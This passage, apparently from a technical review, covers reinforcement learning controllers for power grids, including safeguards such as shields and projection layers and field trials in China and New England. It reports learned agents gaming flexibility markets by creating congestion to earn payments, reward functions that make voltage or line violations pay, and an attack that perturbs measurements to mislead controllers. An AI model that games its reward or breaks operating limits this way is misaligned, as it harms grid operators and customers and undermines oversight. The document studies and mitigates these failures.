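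### Learning agents in flexibility markets

Two recent studies found learning agents doing something similar in local *flexibility markets*, where an operator pays customers to change their consumption or generation. Neither result required a reactive power market. The first study, *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026), is a general benchmark for bidding in five kinds of power market.

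The operator of a 129-bus Swiss feeder runs a flexibility market in which it pays battery companies to keep one line below 98% of its rating. Each company submits a price, a quantity and its planned charging, and its reward is its profit. With 24 companies, the operator bought flexibility in 5.0% of hours when they bid truthfully and in 18.7% when learning agents replaced them. With 34 companies, the share rose from 4.9% to 15.4%. The agents planned charging that raised the expected flow on the line, and the operator then paid batteries behind the line to relieve it.

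Market power had little to do with it. The agents' prices stayed close to the minimum that the market allowed. In the 24-company case, the batteries behind the line could supply almost six times as much as the operator ever needed when all batteries were idle. The agents earned more by selling more, much as the second generator did in the town. (Here too the researchers had enlarged the feeder's load, by half.)

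*Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on which part of the reward leads agents to withhold generation. Its agents sell energy in a local market and then sell flexibility to the operator. Each agent has two parts, one for each market. When the first part's reward counted only income from the energy market, the agent studied most closely withheld almost no generation. When that reward counted income from both markets, the agent held generation back. It lost an average of €92 a week in the energy market, but its income from flexibility rose from €662 to €1,335. In one test week it sold the operator 29.9 MWh of flexibility instead of 17.8 MWh.

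The two versions also differed in what they observed, so the reward may not explain the whole change. This agent's gain from the strategy depended on its location and fell from about €10,000 to €3,000 when Zhang and colleagues moved it to another bus. They do not report how many voltage or line violations the withholding would have caused without the operator's purchases.

Gaming a market can also lose money. Van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements*, simulated a company that charges electric cars on a Dutch-style network and schedules extra charging to earn redispatch payments. They calculated the company's best strategy from price forecasts rather than training a learning agent. On one of the two days they studied, the strategy raised the company's average costs by 16.4%, because day-ahead prices turned out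 close to the fixed redispatch payment of €100 per MWh. The agent in the reactive power market faced no such risk, since all offers were fixed.

### Remedies and what they cost

Wolgast, Veith and Nieße suggest that the operator could replace its absolute limits with soft ones. If it refused to pay more than €100 for each additional Mvar in an hour, for example, a generator that would have sold it 0.4 Mvar would sell only 0.1, and the generator's profit would fall from €40 to €2.50 an hour. But the voltage would then stay outside its band. The price cap acts as a penalty weight on voltage violations, and the operator has to choose how large to make it, as reward designers do. Wolgast, Veith and Nieße also suggest a less heavily loaded network, which avoids that choice but may require new lines.

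An operator could also ignore demand that companies create only to get paid. Pan and colleagues tested a monitor that excluded the charging their agents had added. In the market with 34 companies, daily purchases fell from about 3.2 to 0.15 MWh, and each agent's daily income fell from about 118 Swiss francs to 1. A real operator would find it harder to tell which charging is genuine. Van der Holst and colleagues note that monitoring works less well when companies submit schedules that look reasonable for their equipment.

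They find weaknesses in other proposals too. Price caps and long-term contracts shrink the profit from gaming but don't remove the incentive to do it. Choosing bids partly at random makes gaming riskier, but the results that support this assume many participants, and local networks usually have few.

Local day-ahead prices remove the incentive for inc-dec gaming. If power behind the congested line sold for £20 from the start, the second generator would have nothing to gain. But according to Holmberg, local prices also reduce trading in long-term contracts, make investment riskier, and create price differences between regions that voters may not accept. Germany and Austria keep a single price and pay generators a regulated estimate of their redispatch costs. Holmberg generally prefers market payments, with regulated payments for plants that have too much market power or too much opportunity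 for gaming.

van der Holst and colleagues tested contracts that let the operator reduce a customer's connection capacity on the day before delivery. With three such reductions a day, redispatch costs fell by 24% when the operator ignored the possibility of gaming and by 31% when it anticipated it. The company's own costs hardly changed. These savings are best cases, because the model gives both sides full knowledge of each other's aims and equipment. They also leave out the discount on network charges that customers receive for signing.

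## Violations the reward did not ask for

Violations caused by errors lower the controller's reward, unlike the violations that earned money for the agents in those markets. They can come from exploration during training, from a grid model that leaves something out, or from conditions missing from the training data. A heavier penalty may teach a controller to stay further from the limits, but it doesn't remove these causes. Some researchers therefore enforce limits outside the reward, by checking or changing each action before it reaches the grid.

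### Exploration

A learning controller has to try actions whose results are still unknown, so most algorithms add randomness to its commands during training. Near a limit, this randomness alone can cause violations. If the solar plant's policy has learned to export exactly 2.5 MW, the most the limit allows, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 MW will make the plant break the limit half the time. Those violations are small, averaging about 0.0016 p.u.

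Veith and colleagues saw larger violations when they trained a SAC controller on a medium-voltage test grid with rules from the German distribution grid code. The controller set the reactive power of every load and generator. It repeatedly broke the rules during training, and the reward dropped when the simulator disconnected the affected buses, so these violations were errors. Veith and colleagues attribute them to SAC's exploration noise and its entropy bonus, an extra training reward for varied actions.

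Switching lines at random can do more damage than making random adjustments. Opening a line moves its flow abruptly onto others, and *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (2024) warns that this pushes them closer to their limits and can start a cascade. The paper's method estimates in advance how much of a line's flow would move to each other line, and uses those estimates to choose which lines to switch while exploring.

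Exploration violations do no harm in a simulator, but they matter if a controller trains or keeps learning on a live grid. Exploration can also affect the finished policy. Suppose the solar plant's linear penalty weight is 25,000, ten times the shadow price. With exploration noise on, the best policy aims for about 2.37 MW, far enough below the limit that the noise pushes output over it only a tenth of the time. If the policy keeps that target once the noise is switched off, the plant loses about €6 an hour for a margin it no longer needs.

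*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) reports that agents choosing which power plants to run learned to keep spare plants running because random sampling during training sometimes switched off a plant the grid needed. The agents performed well with this randomness but ran too many plants once it stopped. To test the explanation, the researchers took a policy that ran few plants and trained it further while randomly flipping some of its decisions. The policy learned to run more plants, and the increase was close to the predicted amount when flips were rare.

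### Rules missing from the model

Some controllers simulate an action before taking it, but the simulation may leave out the rule that the action would break. Veith and colleagues built a hybrid agent with an internal model of the grid. The model calculates voltages but omits grid code rules on line loading and rapid voltage changes, as well as the behaviour of other grid users. If an action would cause a bus to be disconnected under one of those rules, the model still treats the bus as in service. The model therefore usually overestimates the reward.

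An agent relying on such a model could choose a forbidden action because the model predicts a high reward for it, but the trial recorded no violations. Veith and colleagues suspect that SAC's safeguard against overestimation helped, since SAC keeps two estimates of future reward and uses the lower one. Their result shows that the gap exists, but not that it causes violations.

### Training data and validity

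Wolgast and Nieße's experiments give stronger evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Their voltage controllers found almost no valid solutions when trained on uniformly random states, and a conventional solver also failed on those states. This is probably because real loads rarely peak together. Drawing 111 loads independently between their lowest and highest values almost always gives a total near the middle of the combined range, which may be far more than the network ever carries.

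Training on data that roughly followed the real distribution removed most of the problem. When Wolgast and Nieße drew each training value from a bell curve around its actual mean, 1.57% of solutions were invalid (about 105 of 6,720 test cases), compared with 1.19% (about 80) after training on realistic time series. The extra violations were errors, because the reward was the same throughout and each episode was a single decision with full information, so the best action in any given state did not depend on the training data. Wolgast and Nieße recommend realistic time series, but warn that these contain few holidays or spells of extreme weather, so a controller trained on them may fail on such days.

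Controllers can also break limits that change after training. In a *PowerZooJax* task with batteries, solar panels and flexible loads, every method had few or no voltage violations when the limits were 0.94 to 1.06 p.u. Pan and colleagues then narrowed this band without retraining the controllers. Those trained with PPO broke the new limits in 4.9 steps per episode and those trained with its Lagrangian version in 7.9, compared with 8.7 for a grid with no control. The controllers behaved as before, and their training had not rewarded them for keeping voltages further inside the old band.

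### Disturbed measurements

A controller can also fail on a familiar grid if its measurements are slightly wrong. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* by changing measurements by up to 5% in ways chosen to cause harm. Their attack doesn't require access to the controller's internal workings. It slightly raises and lowers each measurement, records how the controller's output responds, and estimates which direction does the most damage. It then shifts the measurements in that direction without changing the grid itself.

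One study compared two learned controllers, one trained with PPO and the other with A2C, another standard algorithm, against a conventional controller that plans ahead using a simplified grid model. The reward penalised energy losses, overloads and voltage violations. The table gives average rewards on a 39-bus grid, where values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Correct measurements | Random noise | Harmful changes |
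|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Random noise of the same size did much less damage here, and PPO scored better with it. But on a smaller six-bus grid, random noise lowered PPO's reward from −0.13 to −3.11, so ordinary measurement errors might matter too.

A second attack tried to push the flow on a chosen line towards its limit. In one six-bus simulation, it made the PPO controller charge a battery at peak demand, which overloaded the line for more than 8 of 24 hours. Chen and colleagues write that flows exceeded the safe range by more than three times as much as under model-based control. But over 200 tests, the average flow on the six-bus grid stayed below the line's limit, and the model-based controller kept about three times the margin of the learned ones. Because the disturbances were carefully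 chosen, the comparison would be a poor estimate of how often violations occur in normal operation.

A controller may be able to signal when conditions are unfamiliar. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* trains five networks to predict future returns and uses them to estimate the uncertainty that comes from limits in what the controller has learned. This estimate was clearly higher in conditions outside the training data, and it generally rose as the researchers manipulated sensor readings more heavily. An operator could use it as a warning of possible errors, but preventing those errors requires a separate safeguard.

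### A fallback controller

The hybrid agent that Veith and colleagues built keeps a conventional voltage controller in reserve. That controller follows a simple rule:

$$q_{t+1} = \big[\,q_t - D\,(V_t - 1)\,\big]^+$$

Here $q$ is the reactive power the devices inject, $V$ is the voltage in p.u. and $D$ sets the step sizes. The brackets keep each command within its device's range. If the voltage is above 1 p.u., the rule lowers the injection at every step, which brings the voltage down.

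At each step, the SAC policy and this rule both propose settings. The agent simulates both in its internal model and calculates the reward each would earn. It updates a running average of each method's predicted rewards and applies the proposal from the method with the better average. The averaging prevents rapid switching and keeps the conventional rule in use until SAC's predicted rewards have been higher for some time.

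In a preliminary run of 5,760 steps, the hybrid agent broke no grid code rules, even during training. Its SAC policy soon overtook the conventional rule, and the agent reached a higher reward than SAC alone, so the fallback did not visibly reduce performance. One reason may be that the hybrid agent learns from three examples per step, two simulated and one real.

The agent chooses by average reward and does not check limits directly, so it could still apply a harmful action proposed by SAC if SAC had a good record. One short run on a grid with no other active controllers is too little to show how often this would happen.

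### Projecting actions onto the permitted set

A projection layer replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. If a policy sets the solar plant's export to 4 MW, the layer reduces it to 2.5 MW. Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, do this for five buildings with solar panels and batteries on a 33-bus feeder. Their layer solves

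$$\min_{a'} \|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underline V \le f(o, a') \le \overline V,$$

where $a$ is the set of actions that the buildings' policies propose, $o$ is what they observe, and $f$ predicts the voltage at every bus.

The building owners do not need to know the network's layout, because $f$ is a linear formula fitted to examples of loads and the resulting voltages, which the researchers generated with power flow calculations. Its average error is only about 0.0014 p.u., but if the layer sets an action so that the predicted voltage is exactly 1.05 p.u., the actual voltage may be 1.0514 p.u., so the layer needs a margin to guarantee compliance.

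In a one-week test, the controller with the layer had no voltage violations, while two controllers with penalties had one and three. Its net benefit was 12% below that of an ideal schedule with perfect foresight, compared with 15% and 16% for the others, so the layer did not visibly reduce performance. However, the comparison favors the layer because the penalty was only €1 per p.u., or one cent for an excess of 0.01 p.u. A heavier penalty might have prevented the few violations.

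Projection can also slow learning. If the solar plant's policy proposes 3 MW or 4 MW, the layer reduces either to 2.5 MW, which earns €125 an hour. The policy gets no indication that 3 MW was closer to the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the correction. With a penalty of €10 per MW, for instance, proposing 3 MW would earn €120 and 4 MW would earn €110.

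A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment, or build it into the policy so that training accounts for its effect directly. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable penalties this approach matched or beat the other on a range of tasks.

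A policy may also come to depend on the projection that corrects its actions. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) argues that a network does not learn the limits if its mistakes are always corrected for it. The paper proposes a gradual handover, in which projection determines the actions early in training and the policy takes over as it learns to comply.

### Checking each action before it runs

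A runtime shield simulates each proposed action and blocks it if the result would break a limit. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), the policy proposes a switching action and the shield calculates the line flows one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing in that step.

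Malik also tested a two-level controller, in which a policy chooses a switching goal from a predefined list and a lower layer checks it and carries it out. All controllers trained on a 14-bus grid, and their reward did not include the shield's limits as hard constraints. The table gives averages for episodes of up to 200 steps. A peak loading above 1 means a line exceeded its rating.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
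|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, line outage | PPO | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14-bus grid, line outage | PPO with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14-bus grid, line outage | Two-level with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 118-bus grid | PPO | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 118-bus grid | Two-level, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 118-bus grid | Two-level with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield helped PPO keep the grid running three times as long, but the average peak loading was still 14% over the rating. A shield can reject an action that would cause an overload, but doing nothing instead doesn't remove an overload the outage has already caused. The two-level controller needed the shield only about once every four episodes, so most of its advantage probably came from its choice of actions. On the larger grid, PPO without a shield did almost as well as the full system, which fits poorly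 with Malik's conclusion that single-level learning is insufficient for grid control.

Checking only one step ahead also misses delayed violations. In Henry and Ernst's six-bus network, a battery left empty at 13:00 leads to an overload at 18:00, which a one-step check at 13:00 would not detect. Markgraf and colleagues use a stricter permitted set, which includes an action only if some later sequence of actions can keep the system within its limits from then on, but calculating such a set for a large grid is much harder.

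A better fallback than doing nothing can help. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* previews each action during training with a full power flow calculation. If a voltage would leave the band of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., a module designed to imitate an operator first tries switching a capacitor bank, then adjusts the batteries' reactive power, and then their active power. It repeats this until the violation disappears or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. The learning algorithm stores both the rejected and corrected actions, with a lower reward for the rejected one, so the policy can learn from the difference.

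During training, this method earned slightly less reward than ordinary SAC and had slightly higher energy losses. The researchers then switched off the shield's corrections and tested the policy alone on 50 simulated days. It had no violations, whereas SAC had voltages outside the band in 0.49% of readings. Testing without the shield shows what the policy has learned, while a violation count with the shield running also reflects what the shield prevents. The policy's largest voltage deviation was 0.0489 p.u., close to the limit.

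In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also correct training examples, but they use a language model to suggest safer switching actions. A power flow simulator checks each suggestion before the algorithm learns from it.

Simulating actions takes time and requires an accurate grid model. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that many switching controllers rely on such simulations and proposes a learned filter to narrow the candidate actions instead.

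*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) replaces the simulation with a learned classifier. Its controller shifts power between the phases of a 123-bus feeder and must keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.03 p.u. The classifier scores each proposed action. If the score is positive, the controller applies the action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained mainly for safety, supplies a replacement.

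The classifier can be wrong, so this gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Its training error is at least 1 for every misclassified action, so the average error is an upper bound on the share of unsafe actions. If the average were 0.02, at most 2% of actions would break a limit, or about ten of the 480 steps in a simulated day. The bound holds only if the classifier scores every replacement as safe and conditions are like those in which the researchers measured the error. The classifier also has to learn from examples of violations, and Hussain and colleagues report that the second policy had not learned reliable corrections in the first 1,000 of 13,440 training steps.

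### Telling errors from trade-offs

The simplest way to check whether exploration noise caused the violations is to rerun the trained policy without it. Violations that disappear came from the noise, while those that remain may be trade-offs or learned errors. Many published violation rates were measured without this step. The 0.49% for SAC, for example, comes from a test in which the policy still chose actions partly at random. A policy may also look safer in the rerun than its reward alone would make it, if it learned to stay further from the limits to allow for its own noise.

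Comparing rewards is more informative. A researcher can return the simulation to the moment before a violation, substitute a compliant action, and add up the reward, including penalties, for the rest of the episode. If the compliant action gives a higher total, the violation was an error. If it gives a lower total, the violation may have been a trade-off, but this is less certain because a better compliant action may exist. In the town with the 100 MW line, the overload is a trade-off because it gives a reward of −4,700, while obeying the limit gives −5,000.

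Running a controller with and without a shield gives a rougher version of the same comparison. Malik's shield raised PPO's average reward from 1,820 to 2,412 under normal conditions on the 14-bus grid, which suggests that most of the actions it blocked were errors. When tested alone, the policy trained with operator-style corrections had no violations and 12% lower energy losses than SAC, so SAC's violations were probably not necessary for efficiency.

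Training for longer can also help tell the two apart, since errors from poor learning should become rarer while trade-offs persist. On the 118-bus network, PPO's violations became more common as its costs fell, which suggested a trade-off. But more training on the same data may not reduce errors in unfamiliar conditions. Some policies also get stuck, as the solar plant's did at full export under a fixed charge of €100, and only the reward comparison reveals that kind of error.

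## Evidence from hardware tests and grid operators

Almost every result so far comes from a simulated grid. A few groups have given learned controllers data from a real control room, connected one to physical equipment or let one send commands to a live network. They report few violations, but most of these controllers could have earned little extra reward by breaking a limit.

### Grid Mind and its reproduction

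Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed the voltage controller Grid Mind with funding from the State Grid Corporation of China and described it in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call it autonomous, but in their design human operators verify each proposed action before the grid carries it out.

The controller was trained on a simulated 14-bus grid. Each action sets five generators to one of five voltage levels each, giving 3,125 possible actions. The controller earns 100 points if every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., loses 50 if any bus is outside that band, and loses 100 if any bus is below 0.8 or above 1.25 p.u. Within each zone, the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the violation. But the reward doesn't include costs or energy losses, so the controller can't save money by breaking a limit, and any violations that remain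 are either errors or unavoidable.

Diao and colleagues report excellent performance but give no success rate. With random line outages, their trained controller needed fewer than two actions in most cases.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control*, Thayer and Overbye (2020) rebuilt the experiment and tested their version on 5,000 new cases. With all lines in service, the controller brought every voltage into the band in every case, but it used only two of the 3,125 actions. In the standard version of this grid, three generators start above 1.05 p.u., and even at the highest demand in the experiment no bus falls below about 1.01 p.u. Every case therefore began with some voltages too high, and two fixed sets of generator settings were enough to correct them all.

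With one line out of service, the controller's success rate was 83.8%. When its first action failed, it sometimes repeated that action or cycled through the same few actions until the episode ended.

Thayer and Overbye then made the cases harder by varying total demand between 60% and 140% of normal, changing which generators were running and their starting voltages, and removing a line in every case. They also stopped the controller from repeating an action. The table shows how often each method corrected voltages that started outside the band.

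| Method | Cases corrected |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that adjusts the generator nearest the worst bus | 40.8% |
| Learned controller, rewarded for how far voltages moved towards the band | 36.2% |
| Random actions | 16.5% |
| Learned controller, rewarded for how many buses moved towards the band | 9.6% |

Thayer and Overbye suspect that the simple rule corrected nearly every case that could be corrected. If so, the better learned controller failed to correct about one in nine of those cases, and most of the violations it left could not have been corrected. The two learned controllers differed only in their rewards, and the weaker one did worse than chance. On larger grids with 200 and 500 buses, no learned controller beat the simple rule.

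The reproduction therefore confirmed that a learned controller could solve cases like those in the original experiment, and showed that such cases were a weak test.

### Data from Chinese control rooms

Grid Mind's developers also built a prototype for the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how, from November 2019, the software took a snapshot of the grid every five minutes and calculated new voltage settings for 12 generators around the city of Zhangjiagang. The controller, trained with SAC, had to cut energy losses while keeping voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u. and lines within their ratings.

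Unlike Grid Mind's reward, this one gives the controller something to gain from a violation:

$$r = \begin{cases} -O/10 - U/100 & \text{if any limit is broken} \\ 50 - 1000\,\Delta & \text{if all limits are met and losses fall} \\ -1 - 50\,\Delta & \text{if all limits are met and losses rise by less than 2\%} \\ -100 & \text{if all limits are met and losses rise by 2\% or more} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in losses, $O$ is the sum of the squared overloads, and $U$ is found by multiplying each out-of-band bus's distances from the two voltage limits and summing the products. This is a replacement reward, but its penalty for voltage violations is tiny. A bus at 1.08 p.u. has a $U$ of $0.01 \times 0.11 = 0.0011$, which lowers the reward by about 0.00001 points. If bringing that bus back to 1.07 raises losses by 1%, the reward for complying is −1.5, and if losses rise by 2%, it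 is −100. In both cases the policy that maximizes reward leaves the voltage too high.

If the formula measures flows in MVA, a 30 MVA overload on one line scores −90, which is also better than the score for obeying the limits with 2% higher losses.

Such conflicts seem to have been rare. Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the prototype processed 7,249 snapshots, of which 1,019 had voltage violations. Its settings removed all violations in 1,014 of these and reduced them in the other five. Losses also fell by 3.6% on average, so the controller could usually keep voltages within limits and save energy at the same time. When it can do both, the reward strongly favours staying within the limits. The five remaining cases could be trade-offs, errors or violations that no setting could remove.

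Diao and colleagues also report "valid controls" for 99.41% of cases, which leaves about 43 without them. At most five of those can be the unsolved voltage cases, so the other 38 or so must have failed in another way. They may have missed the target of cutting losses by 0.5%, or the controller may have broken a limit in a snapshot that had been within limits. The second would matter more here, but the published totals do not separate the two.

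These figures come from calculations on snapshots of the real grid, so they do not show that generators carried out the settings. When the paper appeared, a pilot was still under way in which the controller would switch equipment directly in a small zone.

A follow-up study suggests that the Jiangsu cases were easy too. In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected 10,433 snapshots from the same control centre and tried random generator settings on each until one met every limit. On the 1,000 test cases, this took about 12 attempts on average and failed in only 13 cases. A trained SAC controller took one attempt when it succeeded, but it failed in 22 cases. Random search had found settings that met every limit in at least nine of those 22, so those failures were the controller's errors.

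Zhou and colleagues also varied the reward. Training failed when successful steps received no reward, even though unsuccessful steps were penalized. A bonus of 1,000 for success worked well, and it worked equally well when a constant −1 replaced the graded penalty for violations. In this task, the bonus for meeting the limits mattered far more than the shape of the penalty.

*Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used operating data from the much larger East China Grid, trained controllers to restore frequency by adjusting power plants. Three of them fixed every frequency problem in testing, but lines remained overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases. The overloads may have remained because the reward favored frequency over line limits, or because no available action could have fixed both.

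### Tests with ISO New England

ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in the north-eastern United States, worked with university researchers on a later study, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The team tested learned controllers on the operator's own grid model, which they simplified from about 21,000 buses to about 1,200. The controllers did not act on the live grid or advise its operators, despite the paper's title.

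The reward again has three zones. The controller earns $R_p$ if all voltages are between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. and loses $R_n$ if any is outside that band but all are between 0.8 and 1.2. Anything worse, including a power flow with no solution, brings a larger penalty. In some tests, Shi and colleagues also subtracted energy losses $L$ multiplied by a weight $\varepsilon$, in both of the first two zones. Breaking a voltage limit therefore pays if it reduces losses by enough that

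$$\varepsilon\,(L_{\text{comply}} - L_{\text{violate}}) > R_p + R_n.$$

The paper gives no values for these quantities, so it is unclear how close the controllers came to that point.

Shi and colleagues organised their tests around the concerns of system operators:

- *Errors in the grid model*: they trained controllers on models with line impedances wrong by up to 20% and tested them on correct ones. The controllers still corrected voltages quickly, although the errors could make them less effective at reducing losses.
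- *Line outages*: a controller trained on 20 selected outages in the New England model kept voltages under control when those outages occurred. In some cases the outage itself had already removed the violation.
- *Unfamiliar conditions*: the same controller then faced ten new outages in 5,000 test cases and corrected every violation with one action.
- *Unnecessary switching*: on a 200-bus grid, controllers with no incentive to limit switching adjusted between 11 and 17 of the 17 voltage-regulating transformers. With a bonus of 3 points for each transformer left alone, none adjusted more than 14, and most adjusted far fewer.

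The perfect score on new outages is encouraging, but the study did not compare the controller with random settings or a simple rule, so it cannot rule out that these cases were as easy as Grid Mind's.

The switching bonus adds only 51 points for leaving all 17 transformers alone, while correcting the voltage with one action earned 400 in another test on the same grid. If both tests used the same scale, the bonus is far too small to justify leaving a violation uncorrected. Shi and colleagues say voltage control remained reliable, but they report only the number of adjustments at each bonus level, not the number of violations.

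### A converter in the laboratory

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a learned controller on physical equipment in *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022). They used *power hardware-in-the-loop*, a method that connects real devices to a grid simulated in real time. One 30 kVA power amplifier reproduced the voltage at a point on the simulated low-voltage network. Another acted as the converter, and the controller set the converter's reactive power every second.

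The reward favoured voltages close to nominal and added a bonus that grew while the voltage stayed within 0.005 p.u. of nominal. Leaving this band reset the bonus to zero. The controller trained with DDPG for 10,000 seconds, just under three hours, while the power fed into the network changed at random every 50 seconds. The researchers trained a second controller in the same way on a purely simulated version of the setup.

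In testing, the simulated controller kept its reactive power within the range needed for the target band, but the controller on real hardware sometimes left that range, especially when little active power was flowing. Its task was harder because the hardware needed about 50% more reactive power to hold the voltage at nominal, responded more slowly to changes and had noisier measurements. The hardware controller's reward was also still rising when training ended.

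These violations were errors, since the controller lost its bonus when it made them. They broke only the researchers' target, which was narrower than the usual limit for such networks of 10% either side of nominal. The load changes in this setup could not push the voltage past that usual limit, so the test could not show whether a controller would break a grid code limit to gain reward. It does show that real equipment can cause errors that a simulation misses.

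### What operators use

Most public statements from operators describe AI as a source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes decision support systems that give staff real-time insights and recommendations. Aftab Khan, chief strategy officer at PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, was more explicit in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026), writing, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." He added that the operator's discretion mattered more than ever.

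Staff from the grid operators RTE (France), National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany) helped write the *RL2Grid* benchmark, in which Marchesini and colleagues say that existing methods struggle with hard physical constraints. At an industry conference in Berlin in September 2026, Jendrian (2026) presented a control-room tool that uses reinforcement learning to suggest switching actions after a line or generator fails. The tool's controllers were trained on a SimBench model grid.

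Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (June 2026) describes a pilot in Xinchang County, China, that went further by letting a reinforcement learning controller issue commands itself. On 12 June, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local network. The controller ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines operated, which ended the reverse flow. Xinhua reports that local use of renewable energy rose by about 32% from the previous year, and mentions no violations.

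This is the clearest public example of a learned controller with authority over a live grid. But the article does not state the controller's reward, the limits on its commands, or whether a person could block them. If the controller is rewarded for the amount of renewable energy used, it could face the same trade-off as the solar plant at 1.05 p.u.

### The incident record

None of these accounts describes a deployed controller breaking a limit to earn more reward, though incident databases or utilities' internal records may contain such a case. The lack of a public example is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, partly because so few learned controllers have had the authority to act. Short pilots can also miss rare violations. If a controller broke a limit once a year on average, a 100-day pilot would have about a three in four chance of recording no violations. A clean record would be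 extremely unlikely at one violation every eight days, the rate for some of the simulated dispatch controllers.

When operators must approve a controller's actions, incident reports miss part of the problem. If the controller proposes an action that would cause an overload and an operator rejects it, the grid stays within its limits and there is no incident to report. The controller may still have learned to choose such actions, and might cause overloads if the operator later let it act alone.

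Even when a violation occurs, its cause may be hard to establish. Grid records would show a voltage of 1.06 p.u. whether the controller gained reward from it, made an error or had no better option. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the reward function and a simulation of the alternatives. Public reporting may not help much either. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), finds no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector, so a utility may have no specific duty to say that a learned controller was involved. The paper recommends that high-consequence actions, such as automatic protection, have fallback systems and conditions for manual control.

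The lack of reported failures is stronger evidence about large failures than about small ones. Investigators publish detailed accounts of major blackouts, as they did after Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, and a learned controller that caused one would be hard to overlook. Small voltage excursions and brief overloads don't receive this scrutiny, and most of the simulated controllers produced violations of this kind. Operators could learn more about these violations by logging every action a controller proposes, including those they reject, along with the predicted reward and the limits the action would have broken.

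## Can violations be predicted from the reward function?

Predicting violations from the reward function would let a designer correct the reward before training, rather than discover the violations later in the controller's logs. One approach uses a conventional solver to compare the reward gained by breaking a limit with the penalty for breaking it. Another samples random actions to check whether lower operating costs tend to coincide with staying within limits.

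### Comparing penalty weights with shadow prices

A linear penalty deters a small violation if its weight exceeds the limit's shadow price. To predict violations with this rule, a designer collects a representative set of grid states, such as every hour of the past year, and solves an optimal power flow for each one with all limits enforced. Solvers commonly return each limit's shadow price with the solution. If the shadow price is zero, relaxing the limit would gain nothing, so the limit needs no penalty. If it is positive but below the penalty weight, the best policy should comply, and if it is above the weight, the best policy breaks the limit.

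Suppose the solar plant's linear weight is 5,000. The export limit's shadow price is 50 times the electricity price, so the weight is too low whenever power sells for more than €100 per MWh. But the limit binds only when the plant has enough sun to export more than 2.5 MW. The designer would forecast violations in sunny hours with prices above €100, and none in cloudy hours at any price. If the highest price in any sunny hour was €180, the weight would have to exceed 9,000 to prevent all violations.

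The weight and the shadow price must be in the same units, which is easy to get wrong. In the transmission task of *PowerZooJax*, Pan and colleagues multiply operating cost by 0.0001 before training. A penalty of 1 per MW of overload added to that scaled reward would be equivalent to £10,000 per MW.

Optimisation theory supports the idea of a minimum penalty weight. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (2019) studies a simplified power flow problem in which all the line and generator limits must hold at once with a set probability. It cites a theorem that, under standard assumptions, minimising cost plus a linear penalty also solves the problem with the limits enforced, provided the penalty's weight is above some finite value. The theorem doesn't give that value, which depends on the grid and its prices.

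The forecast also needs an accurate grid model. Suppose the designer's model has the voltage rising by 0.02 p.u. per MW, but the true figure is 0.015. At €50 per MWh, the designer would calculate the plant's shadow price as 2,500 when it is actually about 3,300, so a weight of 3,000 would look sufficient but fail. With batteries or slow generators, the solver has to optimise the whole day at once, because an action at 13:00 can determine what is possible at 18:00.

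A shadow price also describes only small violations. As the cosine example showed, a large violation can increase the reward even when a small one does not. The designer can cover both cases by having the solver maximise the training reward, including the penalty, without enforcing the operating limits. The solution shows which limits the best policy would break and by how much. This method works for any penalty shape the solver can handle.

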